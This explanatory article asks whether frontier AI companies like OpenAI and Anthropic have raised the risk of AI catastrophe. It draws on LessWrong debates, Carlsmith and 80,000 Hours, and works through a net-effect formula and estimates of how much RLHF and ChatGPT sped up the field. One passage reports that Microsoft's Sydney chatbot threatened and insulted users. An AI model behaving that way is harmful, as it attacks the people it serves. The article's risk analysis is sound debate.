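# Have frontier AI companies made AI less safe, and are narrow AI companies different?

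## What is the claim, and who makes it?

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of the day. The leading ones aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some people who worry that such systems could cause a catastrophe believe that every frontier company has made a catastrophe more likely. They think better of narrow AI companies, which sell AI for a limited set of tasks, such as making images or music, and do not themselves aim to build AGI. Others share the worry but believe that at least the more careful frontier companies lower the risk.

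The catastrophe in question is human extinction, or a lasting loss of human control over the future. It could happen if an AI system pursued goals that its developers never intended, or if a small group of people used AI to seize power. Researchers call the work of making an AI system pursue the intended goals alignment. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more. He was about to start work at Anthropic, one of the companies that build the technology.

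A company's net effect is how much it changes the probability of such a catastrophe, compared with a world without the company. A net-negative company raises that probability and a net-positive one lowers it.

The main frontier companies in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also train large general-purpose models. In a 2026 issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark counted two younger firms, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, among the major Western labs. He was writing about a statement in which some 1,300 employees asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

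The usual argument against these companies is that they leave everyone else less time to reduce the risks of AI. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a short version. The leading companies all aim to build powerful general systems, and nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe. Most jobs at these companies, including those in marketing and fundraising, help the systems arrive sooner. Competition makes this worse because each developer feels pressure to move faster or spend less on safety when rivals may get ahead, a pressure known in the field as race dynamics. A new company can therefore do harm beyond its own models if it pushes the others to hurry. 80,000 Hours finds this argument very powerful but not always decisive, and its overall recommendation on working at a frontier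 company is "it's complicated".

### The April 2025 discussion

*What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, an April 2025 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, contains both the harsh verdict on frontier companies and the mild one on narrow companies. A member of Coordinal Research, a group that works on automating safety research, started the discussion after people from the research institute Epoch AI founded the startup Mechanize. The poster had wavered for three years over whether a for-profit company could help with AI safety, and hoped that its profits could pay for more safety researchers. The poster asked whether a startup that brings AGI slightly closer, but solves core alignment problems on the way, would still be net negative. The poster also suspected that safety-minded people give up too easily when they try to think of a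 startup that would help.

One commenter disagreed with that last point, arguing that safety-conscious people were starting too many companies, not too few. They had already started many for-profit companies, and as far as the commenter could tell, "every single one" had been net negative. The commenter did not rule out a good idea for an AI startup, but expected the median idea that someone believes to be net positive to actually be net negative.

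The same commenter then called this statement too general and revised it to "every generalist frontier AI company has been net negative". They added that narrow AI companies that provide useful services and have about zero chance of accelerating AGI are probably net positive. Another participant replied that they had been about to mention Haize Labs and Gray Swan AI, two startups that work on making models harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards). If these startups do reduce risk, they are counterexamples to the original statement but not to the revised one, since neither is a frontier company.

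The correction narrowed the claim and also changed its basis from founders' motives to what companies build. The claim now covers a frontier company whose founders never considered safety, and excludes a small safety startup whose founders were worried about it. The thread is a good source for the claim itself, but the commenter offered no evidence for either version.

habryka, another participant, drew the line in nearly the same place. Almost all startups are good for the world on this view, and the few harmful ones usually make a deliberate bet on building very powerful AGI or on speeding up AI research with AI. habryka also had an explanation for why safety-minded founders make that bet so often. They expect AGI and automated research when most investors do not, so these are the areas where they see profits that others miss. Anthropic's origin suggests a different motive, at least for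 that company: according to 80,000 Hours, seven employees left OpenAI in 2021 to start it, and differences over safety played a part. Participants did not agree on where Anthropic belongs, and one who sorted companies into positive, negative and debatable put it among the debatable.

The poster also mentioned the harsher position that any AI startup is bad because it draws investment into AI and so shortens the time to AGI. That position covers narrow AI companies too.

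### Different claims in the same words

"Net negative" can mean bad for safety or bad for the world, and people in the thread meant different things by it. habryka defended the music generator Suno and the image generator Midjourney mainly by arguing that, like most companies, they make the world better by solving problems for people. Their link to safety was slight. Suno had helped the community make an album, and Midjourney had helped improve LessWrong. Others objected that the question had been about companies that help with AI safety.

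The confusion matters most for the favourable verdict on narrow companies. A company with zero chance of accelerating AGI does no harm by acceleration, but that is true by definition and isn't evidence about real companies. Such a company also has about zero net effect on the risk of catastrophe, unless it helps with safety in some other way. The useful services that the commenter mentioned benefit customers, which makes the company good for the world but not necessarily good for safety. Real companies are harder to judge, because a company can sell AI for a limited set of tasks and still have some chance of speeding up AGI.

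Someone can also think the companies are bad for the world while giving little weight to the catastrophe that worries Carlsmith. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but that the attempt can still do damage. Carlsmith grants that advanced AI could bring serious medical and economic benefits, but says that they do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. A person could accept all of those benefits and still judge a company harmful to safety.

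The claim could also be about every frontier company or about the average one. The commenter's corrected version uses the word "every", so a single net-positive company would refute it, but would not refute a claim about the average. This is why so much of the argument is about Anthropic, which many people regard as the most likely exception. Even if Anthropic were net positive, the case against OpenAI or Meta would be unchanged. A third version is about the companies collectively. Together they account for nearly all frontier development, but removing any one of them might change little if rivals would quickly fill its place. A person could then believe that the industry as a whole has raised the risk a great deal and that each company alone has raised it only slightly.

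"Has been net negative" is a verdict on the past, whereas people who defend a company often have its future in mind. Carlsmith says that Anthropic's researchers played a meaningful role in accelerating AI capabilities, and gives as an example the work of Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, on early GPT models. He nonetheless judges the company net positive "in expectation", that is, averaged over the ways things could go. That judgement is hard to check against the record because some of the good he hopes for has yet to happen, such as a large shift to automated alignment research at the right moment. He is wary of counting on such actions where they would mean large commercial losses for Anthropic.

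Even if a company has made AI less safe, it should not necessarily close, because closing would not undo the acceleration it has already caused and would end any good it might still do. A company with a good record could still do harm later. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

He also separates whether a company makes the actual world worse from whether anyone should permit what it does. In his opinion, a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to develop superintelligence with today's knowledge, and no private company should be in a position to impose this much risk on everyone alive. But he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally, because in the actual world others would go on building. Whether it should shut down depends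 on a comparison with a world in which the others carry on without it. His opinion about what a wiser world would allow compares Anthropic with a world in which everyone stops, so it doesn't settle that question, though critics sometimes quote it as if it did.

80,000 Hours thinks that some roles, such as alignment research or protecting models from theft, can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall. An anonymous expert it quotes also defended some work on capabilities. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds about one part in 6,000 to the field. The expert thought the experience that person gains could matter more for safety than this small addition, but said the argument does not apply to big actors such as significant labs.

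### Who accepts it and who does not

Mikhail Samin is one of those who broadly accept the claim. He wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic's participation in the race makes everyone's death sooner and more likely, and he urged people not to work there on capabilities. Carlsmith rejects the claim for Anthropic, mainly because he expects the good that a careful company can do at the frontier to outweigh what it adds to racing and acceleration, though he is less sure of this than he would like.

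Others think that nobody can yet tell whether the effect is good or bad. One person who answered Samin was confident that Anthropic cares about humanity's survival but unsure whether its capabilities work helps, and suspected that the company is unsure too. Even a sincere company can be net negative. *AI safety needs startups*, a 2026 post that uses Anthropic as its main example, describes the company as founded explicitly for safety and now clearly accelerating the frontier, but calls its net effect "a more complicated question". In 80,000 Hours' earlier *Anonymous advice*, which collects answers from 11 experts, the first expert wanted AI labs to slow down somewhat but did not find it obvious that capabilities work is net negative.

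Several of these people have ties to the companies they are judging. Carlsmith published his assessment of Anthropic after leaving his old job and before starting his new one at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. But a financial tie does not always produce a favourable view. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had invested in Anthropic and other AI labs, told Semafor in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (April 2023) that he was disappointed in them for not signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause on new AI research. An institute he co-founded had organised the letter. Clark said Anthropic does not sign petitions as a matter of policy.

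## How can a company's net effect on safety be judged?

To judge a company's net effect on safety, it helps to list both the harm and the good it may do. Most of the debate concerns seven factors: acceleration, the effect on rivals, safety research, influence on law, public understanding, the use of talent and money, and the chance that the company leads the field in place of a worse one.

### What goes into the account

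Acceleration means bringing dangerous capabilities forward in time, usually by weeks or months. It counts as a harm because most ways of reducing the risk take time. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan, published in July, that would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year. According to the plan, a slower pace would ease several problems, including loss of control over AI, governments' lack of time to work out policy, and the concentration of power in a few companies and countries.

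The best evidence of how much a company sped up AI is the gap between when it reached a capability and when the next developer did, or would have. The kind of work also matters. 80,000 Hours has the impression that training larger models on more data does most to bring powerful AI closer, and that adjusting a finished model or building applications on it does less. But good products attract investment that pays for larger models. Any estimate of how much ChatGPT sped up the field has to include this indirect effect, which is hard to measure.

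Moving faster could also lower the risk in some ways. If AI research slowed down while the world's computing power kept growing, a situation researchers call a hardware overhang, developers could later scale up very suddenly. The world would then have less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. OpenAI has made the related argument that developing and releasing AI quickly gives society more chance to adapt. 80,000 Hours thinks that the large computing power ventures of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, undermine the argument in the company's case but do not refute it in general.

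A company can speed up its rivals by making them race, or by leaking or publishing its insights. It can also slow them down by competing for the same limited computing power, staff and investment. Rivals may copy good habits as well as bad ones. Evidence would include rivals bringing launches forward, shortening safety tests or adopting safety rules soon after the company acted. Internal messages and testimony are better evidence than timing alone, since a rival may have planned the change anyway. Formal models of AI races can suggest which effect to expect, but not which one occurred.

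Safety research counts in a company's favour only if others could not have done it or would have done it later. Staff at a frontier company have stronger models and more computing power than most outsiders. Good evidence of such a contribution would be a method that developers use, that still works on more capable models, and that outsiders could not have produced. A long list of publications is weak evidence. Some safety research also makes AI more capable in general (capability spillover). An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. 80,000 Hours notes that many people consider it an alignment technique and that it has arguably sped up the whole field.

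Companies can help governments write good laws or help block them. 80,000 Hours has the impression that AI companies were instrumental in the US executive order on safe AI. It also warns that companies' policy staff have a conflict of interest, because they are shaping the rules for their own employer and its competitors. The relevant evidence is which bills a company supported or opposed, what amendments it asked for, and whether the final law was stronger or weaker as a result. General statements in favour of regulation are weak evidence, since a company can make them and still oppose every particular bill.

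A frontier company may see a danger before anyone else and can warn the public, but a warning only helps if people believe it. One commenter on Carlsmith's post observed that many people think the companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed the same suspicion in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, and thought it simpler to suppose that the people at these companies believe what they say. Another commenter quoted Holden Karnofsky, who said, speaking only for himself, that in an unclear case, whether he would pause would depend on the likely reaction. A pause might create political will for regulation, or people might laugh at it and continue the race. A company can also leave the public too confident. Carlsmith worries that people will see a safety researcher's decision to work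 at a company as a stronger endorsement than the researcher intends. Surveys of legislators and voters before and after a disclosure would be useful evidence of how it affects their views.

The effect of a company's use of talent and money on safety depends on what the same people and funds would otherwise have done. Todd estimates that only 1,000 or 2,000 people work full time on the risk of losing control of AI, compared with perhaps 100,000 to a million who work on making AI more capable. A company that hires 100 of those safety workers has taken on 5% to 10% of the field. They may do better work there, but Carlsmith lists drawbacks to having so many safety workers at Anthropic, including groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company, and overreliance on a single organisation.

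Staff may also give away some of the wealth the company creates. An Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith said that the company matches relatively early employees' donations of shares three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. Another participant was disappointed that nobody seemed to have done anything interesting with an earlier chance to sell shares. The employee answered that some very substantial things had been done but were still largely confidential. Outsiders can't count such donations in a company's favor until they can see what the money funded.

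The last entry is the chance that the company leads the field in place of a worse one. Todd explains why the leader's identity could matter a great deal. If two companies both grow exponentially, a two-month gap stays at two months, but if AI systems begin to improve AI research, growth could become faster than exponential and the gap would widen. The leader might then gain a digital workforce as large as a nation's. To claim credit for leading, a company has to show that someone more reckless would otherwise have led and that it would itself be more careful once ahead. Its past decisions are the best evidence of how careful it would be. Todd recommends looking at whether a company made the hard decision in a particular case and whether it kept its commitments. 80,000 Hours similarly advises looking at big expenditures, corporate deals and other costly choices before company statements.

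### A simple formula

A short formula combines these entries:

**added risk = (months of acceleration × risk added per month) + policy harm − safety research benefit − (chance of displacing a worse leader × risk saved if it does)**

Everything is measured in percentage points of the probability of catastrophe, and a positive result means the company raises the risk. The months of acceleration include any speeding up or slowing down of rivals. Policy harm includes effects on public understanding, and is negative if the company helps more than it hinders. The research benefit includes safety work the company funds elsewhere, minus what its safety staff would have achieved in other jobs.

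Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company brings dangerous AI forward by 2 months and each month adds 0.3 percentage points of risk, for a total of 0.6 points. It does no policy harm, and its safety research removes 0.3 points. It also has a 25% chance of displacing a worse leader, which would lower the risk by 2 points, for an expected reduction of 0.5 points. The net effect is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 points, so the company lowers the risk overall.

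Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change to the invented example | Added risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No change | −0.2 |
| 4 months of acceleration instead of 2 | +0.4 |
| 0.3 points of policy harm | +0.1 |
| No benefit from safety research | +0.1 |
| No chance of displacing a worse leader | +0.3 |
| 0.1 points of risk per month instead of 0.3 | −0.6 |

With the other inputs unchanged, the company breaks even at about 2.7 months of acceleration (0.8 ÷ 0.3). It is beneficial at 2 months and harmful at 3, and probably no one can estimate acceleration that precisely. The original result of −0.2 is 0.6 points of harm minus 0.8 points of benefit, so the two would cancel out if the harm were a third larger.

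The formula also helps explain why people who agree on the facts about a company can disagree about its effect. Todd thinks much of the disagreement over working at AI companies comes from different estimates of the overall probability of catastrophe. Those who think catastrophe is very likely and alignment research is hopeless see an indefinite pause as the only option. In the formula, they would set the benefit of research close to zero, and also the benefit of a better leader, because a careful company that cannot align its AI fails as well. That leaves only acceleration and policy harm, and even a little of either makes the company's net effect negative.

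*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues along these lines. The author blames Anthropic's leading researchers for rapidly scaling up the GPT models and for starting a "safety-first" company that in practice competed on capabilities. The author claims that each shortened the time available so much that no later action could make up for it. The essay gives technical safety research little or no weight, partly because the author believes nobody can control AGI well enough to stay safe. A reader who doesn't share that belief would have to estimate the value of the research before accepting the verdict. The author says that the essay is not a balanced analysis and that it leaves out other positive contributions.

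Multiplying months by a fixed risk per month is a simplification. A month gained shortly before AI systems can do most AI research may be worth much more than a month gained ten years earlier, and delay may stop helping at some point. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* estimates that the future is worth about 30–50% more if advanced AI arrives on a medium timeline than on a short one, and 55–90% more than on a long one. The main problem with early arrival is a greater risk of extreme concentration of power, and the main problem with late arrival is the increased influence of authoritarian governments. These estimates cover how good the future would be overall, not just the probability of catastrophe, but they are a reason to doubt that every month of acceleration does the same harm.

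The formula also does not account for when a catastrophe happens. If a company makes one happen a year earlier without making it more likely, the company adds no risk under the formula, although everyone alive would lose a year of life.

### Choosing the world without the company

Each number in the formula depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the company. Carlsmith says he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but other people may imagine a different alternative. Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it either more careful or faster, started a nonprofit, or left AI altogether. The worst comparison is with a world where nobody builds frontier AI, because removing one company would not produce that world.

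The choice also determines which actions count. The early scaling of GPT models took place at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed. It counts when judging the people who later founded Anthropic, but not when judging the effect of Anthropic itself, because it would have happened without the company.

Replaceability is whether, and how soon, others would have done the same thing anyway. If a company releases a capability that its nearest rival would have released two months later, it has brought that capability forward by two months, however many years of work went into it. Likewise, if a university group would have published the company's main safety result two months later, the company deserves credit only for those two months. Defenders of a company sometimes treat its harms as replaceable and its research as unique, and critics sometimes do the reverse.

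Replaceability can also hide harm that several companies do together. Suppose two companies would reach a dangerous capability on the same day, with the next developer twelve months behind. If either company disappeared, the capability would still arrive that day, so each could truthfully say that it had caused no acceleration. Yet together they have brought the danger forward by a year. Judging each company alone is right when deciding whether that company should stop while the others continue, but a decision about a law or agreement that would bind all of them should count the full year.

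By contrast, companies can claim too much credit for displacing a worse leader. If five companies each claimed a 25% chance of leading in place of a worse one, their chances would add up to 125%, even though only one company can lead. Carlsmith believes that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. Each company can point to the others as its justification, so this reasoning can keep them all racing even if they would all prefer to stop. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, told Todd that the same reasoning is a cause of the competition between the companies.

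An assessor can easily count the same effect twice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback should be counted as both a benefit and a harm, because it improved safety but also sped up AI development. But an assessor who has already subtracted that harm from the research benefit should not count it again in the months of acceleration. Similarly, a careful company that leads the field may be safer because of its own alignment research. Counting that research once as a benefit, and again in the risk reduced by having a careful company in the lead, would make the company look better than it is.

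### The per-dollar estimate

Some people have tried to score a company's overall effect. In a LessWrong discussion about Anthropic, one participant proposed a scale for a company's influence on the future per dollar it spends. The worst AI company would score −100, one half as bad would score −50, and one that did good could score above zero. Another participant set the average company at −100 instead and gave Anthropic −75, arguing that it makes things worse by adding competition, but that a superintelligence under its control would be a little less likely to kill everyone.

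A score of −100 does not stand for any number of percentage points, so nobody can put it into the formula or check it against events. The scores only rank companies and show roughly how far apart they are. On this scale, Anthropic is harmful, but about a quarter less harmful per dollar than the average company. Total harm also depends on spending, so at these scores Anthropic would do more harm than an average company if it spent over a third more. The person who proposed the scale also saw that it could be unfair to small companies, because each new company adds one more competitor no matter how little it spends.

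The baseline for the −75 is also unclear. It might describe the harm from Anthropic's spending by itself. In that case, a dollar that went to Anthropic instead of an average company would replace −100 with −75 and make the world slightly better. If more than three quarters of Anthropic's money would otherwise have gone to average companies, Anthropic would be net positive even though its score is negative. But the answer mentions added competition, which suggests that −75 is already a comparison with a world without Anthropic. This adjustment would then count the same benefit twice.

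The person who gave the estimate was not very sure of it. They put a significant probability, though below 50%, on Anthropic having the worst actual consequences of any company, because its attention to safety might create a false sense of security and so prevent good regulation. Another participant's uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude, but they gave every company a negative score and thought Anthropic was doing more damage than OpenAI. Both thought frontier companies are harmful, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic is better than the others. Their numbers show what two people believed, but are not independent evidence that the companies are harmful.

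### Assessors with a stake in the answer

The people who know most about a company often work there, and many own shares in it. Carlsmith accepts that staff with shares could lose a lot of money by choosing safety over commercial success, especially if the company dropped out of the AI race. When a commenter pressed him on this, he said he would accept Anthropic equity for now and keep reconsidering. He gave weight to what he could donate, but also to his own security and freedom and to helping his family.

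An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said they hardly thought about the value of their shares when arguing internally for costly safety measures. Another participant replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The employee agreed that outsiders should find this risk plausible, but thought that friends, status and the pleasure of being well informed were stronger sources of bias than equity.

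Another commenter pointed out that critics face social pressure too. Someone whose friends all regard the frontier companies as reckless may lose standing by defending one of them. Neither group should be ignored for this reason, but it is worth asking assessors what their verdicts are based on. A reader can check an estimate of two months' acceleration against release dates without knowing who made it. Assessors could also write down in advance what would change their minds. Because standards can slide gradually, Todd similarly suggests that people who join AI companies make a written commitment to close friends about what they will do if a certain kind of thing happens.

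### A company and its employees

Employees of the same company can have different effects on safety, so one can do good even if the company does net harm. Suppose the invented company causes 4 months of acceleration and so raises the risk by 0.4 points. A researcher there who reduces the risk by 0.01 points without speeding anything up is still doing good. Carlsmith accepts this reasoning. He says his decision to work at Anthropic does not depend on whether the company is net positive, and that he knows safety researchers who he believes do good at institutions much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative.

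80,000 Hours currently gives different advice for different roles. It guesses that the value of communications work depends heavily on how responsible the company is, while protecting models from theft is worthwhile at any of the companies. It recommends avoiding roles that mainly help the company succeed, unless the applicant has great trust in its leadership and structures. It also generally advises against work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, but allows exceptions.

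80,000 Hours is not convinced by the argument that someone else would do the job if an applicant turned it down. A company that makes an offer probably expects the applicant to do the job better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, so one more hire increases the amount of work that gets done. The guide considers replaceability usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It also sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it. That case concerns what a person should do, and it would hold even if their refusal had no effect on the risk.

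An employee's effect can also change over time. The guide reports that some companies have encouraged applicants for safety roles to try other roles instead. High pay and shares that reward staff for staying can make it hard to leave, so the guide advises people to be financially and psychologically ready to quit. Todd doubts that most people can last at a company whose mission they disagree with, and says they tend to leave after a couple of years. But he finds it scary to imagine top companies with no safety-minded staff.

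80,000 Hours' 2026 page *What should you do next?* tells frontier company employees that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". Its examples from OpenAI include current staff whose concerns about the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments. The other two are people who have since left: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Their work since leaving belongs in an assessment of their careers, but crediting OpenAI with it would be hard to justify.

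## Have frontier companies brought dangerous capabilities forward?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were the best-known companies aiming at AGI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and people who feared advanced AI had helped to start or fund all three. The companies then did much of the work that turned language models into a major industry, and few people in this debate deny that they sped AI up. Estimates of the speedup range from a few days to a few decades. The range is wide partly because some estimates cover the effect of one training method, others that of one product, and others that of all three companies together.

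### Safety-minded founders and funders

Shane Legg already regarded advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction when he co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Jaan Tallinn invested early, and Google bought the company in 2014. The next year, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, partly because they did not want Google to control the technology.

OpenAI later received a $30 million grant on the advice of Holden Karnofsky. According to the essay that calls Anthropic's leading researchers moderate accelerationists, this grant kept OpenAI running after Musk, its biggest backer, left, and reassured safety researchers who had doubts about OpenAI. Anthropic's first investors, in 2021, included Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whom Karnofsky had advised to invest. About a year later, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX,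 bought non-voting shares for $500 million.

When these founders chose to pursue AGI in the 2010s, most AI researchers avoided talking about it, and it attracted far less investment than it does now. Some people therefore think the field would have taken much longer to pursue AGI without them.

### Scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3

Early on, OpenAI sped up AI progress mainly by training much bigger language models than anyone else. Dario Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the essay, in about three years the researchers increased the training data 100-fold, the parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) 1,000-fold, and the computing power 10,000-fold. In January 2020, Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and others published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably with its size, data and computing power. Those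 four were more than half of Anthropic's founding team.

Publishing the research mattered as well as training the models. The scaling paper gave other developers a reason to spend more, and the GPT-3 paper described much of what to build. Amodei had hoped that getting ahead would give his team time to make the models safe before anyone released them. But OpenAI soon offered GPT-3 commercially, apparently against his wishes.

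The essay guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. The main evidence is that Google's executives treated language models as an emergency only after ChatGPT came out. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design GPT models rely on, but even after GPT-3, its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, could not persuade executives to invest much more in language models.

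This evidence supports a gap, but "a few years" may be too long. Google had a conversational model called LaMDA by early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so by then it mostly lacked the willingness to release one. But LaMDA came after GPT-3, and Google might have built it later, or smaller, if OpenAI had not shown what scale could do. Much of the history in the essay comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. An Anthropic employee who replied to the essay said that Hao was not a reliable source on the company and that many of the factual claims were wrong, but did not say which.

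### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A newly trained language model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* shows two models completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model without further training gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The model with further training gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

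Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one way to do this further training. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers written by people. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. Developers then train a separate model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that it gives answers the reward model scores highly.

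Paul Christiano, who did much to develop the method, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He joined OpenAI in 2017 and planned to start with simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, convinced him to use feedback from real people from the start. The first project worked surprisingly well, but an early attempt on language models in mid-2017 did not. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed the first version for language models in 2019, alongside the work on GPT-2. Christiano then led the team until he left at the start of 2021. By then, some of its members were applying the results to products.

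Christiano wanted RLHF to be a first step towards harder alignment methods, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. He gave several reasons for thinking that it had sped up AI progress only slightly. Training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, so he thought RLHF made little difference to profits at the time. He also thought that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable, and that safety researchers were too few, and too little focused on speeding up AI, to account for much of its progress.

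Christiano later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models might have put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He also guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during 2017–2020 and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But he was judging his own work, and the guess covers only his contribution, not that of OpenAI or ChatGPT.

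### Did RLHF make ChatGPT possible?

Oliver Habryka, who posts on LessWrong as habryka, objected in the comments that ChatGPT had just shown the opposite. He believed that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it had removed a bottleneck to commercial use. Companies worried about embarrassing output, and RLHF let them control a model in ways that would be hard with imitation alone. He said that a year and a half had passed after GPT-3 without a product like ChatGPT. The gap was about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

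Christiano replied that other changes mattered more. OpenAI had trained the model to talk directly with users and released it in a form that was easy to try, and people had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Participants tried to settle this by comparing two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained the older one, text-davinci-002, to imitate its own most highly rated answers, and trained text-davinci-003 using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano saw only modest differences between them. Someone who used the models most days agreed that the big improvement came with text-davinci-002. Another participant found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better from the first day.

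The comparison is a weaker test than it appears. Both models used human ratings, so it measures only what the reinforcement learning step added, not the full effect of human feedback. The models may also have had different training data. And average quality doesn't quite address Habryka's point, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers.

Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, was a better test. It was released in February 2023 and threatened and insulted some users. He believed, though as an outsider he was guessing, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he called the result economically unviable. Another participant thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

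They also disagreed about who else would have done the work. Christiano was confident that John Schulman, whose team he credited with ChatGPT, would have built RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was not persuaded by this example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercial use. Habryka said the only other capabilities lab with its own RLHF system at the time was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, so it did not show that an unconnected team would have built one.

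Habryka's case that training with human feedback (RLHF) helped make chatbots marketable seems fairly strong. His claim that RLHF caused most of ChatGPT's success is weaker, because the free chat interface arrived at the same time. Christiano himself thought the better argument against safety-minded researchers was that they had helped train language models at all, not that they had worked on RLHF. He also said it was reasonable to regard the release of ChatGPT as "a really destructive decision by OpenAI".

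### How many weeks did ChatGPT add?

In the same exchange, Habryka tried to quantify the acceleration. He first estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly inside Google and across the wider industry. He reasoned that it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that its user base resembled those of other products worth that much. After seeing a report that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

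Christiano thought Habryka's $10 billion figure was unreasonable until he learned how broadly Habryka defined AI investment. Habryka estimated the 2023 total at $200–500 billion, including large technology companies' internal spending. Ten billion is 2–5% of that, and Christiano accepted the percentage. Christiano converted it into time himself, but both dollar figures behind it came from Habryka.

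| Step | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment caused by ChatGPT | accepts $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Total AI investment in 2023 | accepts $200–500 billion | $200–500 billion |
| Increase | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Extra weight because the money aims more directly at AGI | none | 3–5 times |
| AGI brought forward by the extra investment | 1–2 weeks, or under 1 if it lasts one year | 8–16 weeks, including a chance of a much worse race |
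| AGI brought forward by the ChatGPT release, all things considered | 1–4 weeks | no separate figure |

If investment doubles at a steady rate, a lasting increase by a fraction *x* puts it ahead of schedule by

**time gained = doubling time × log₂(1 + x)**

With an illustrative doubling time of one year, a 2% increase gains about a week and a half and a 5% increase gains nearly four weeks. AI progress depends on more than money, so Christiano's 1–2 weeks is plausible if the inputs are right. Multiplying it by Habryka's factor of 3–5 gives 3–10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate comes from a small chance that ChatGPT made the race much worse, and from his belief that the money would draw in further investment.

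The total is the least certain input. One commenter thought Habryka's figure was too high. If four large companies each spent $50 billion, and each employee cost $900,000 including equipment, every company would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total staff of 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter thought $50 billion for the major companies combined was more likely. With that total, $10 billion is an increase of 20%, and the formula gives nearly 14 weeks. Another participant replied that the high total was easier to defend if it included investment in computer chips.

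A fixed extra $10 billion a year soon matters very little in a market as large as AI has become. In November 2026, before its shares began trading, Anthropic was preparing for what could be the biggest stock offering ever, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If total investment doubled every year, the 2–5% figure for 2023 would shrink to 0.25–0.6% by 2026. But if ChatGPT started the boom, its effect would have grown with the boom, and an estimate based on $10 billion would miss most of that effect.

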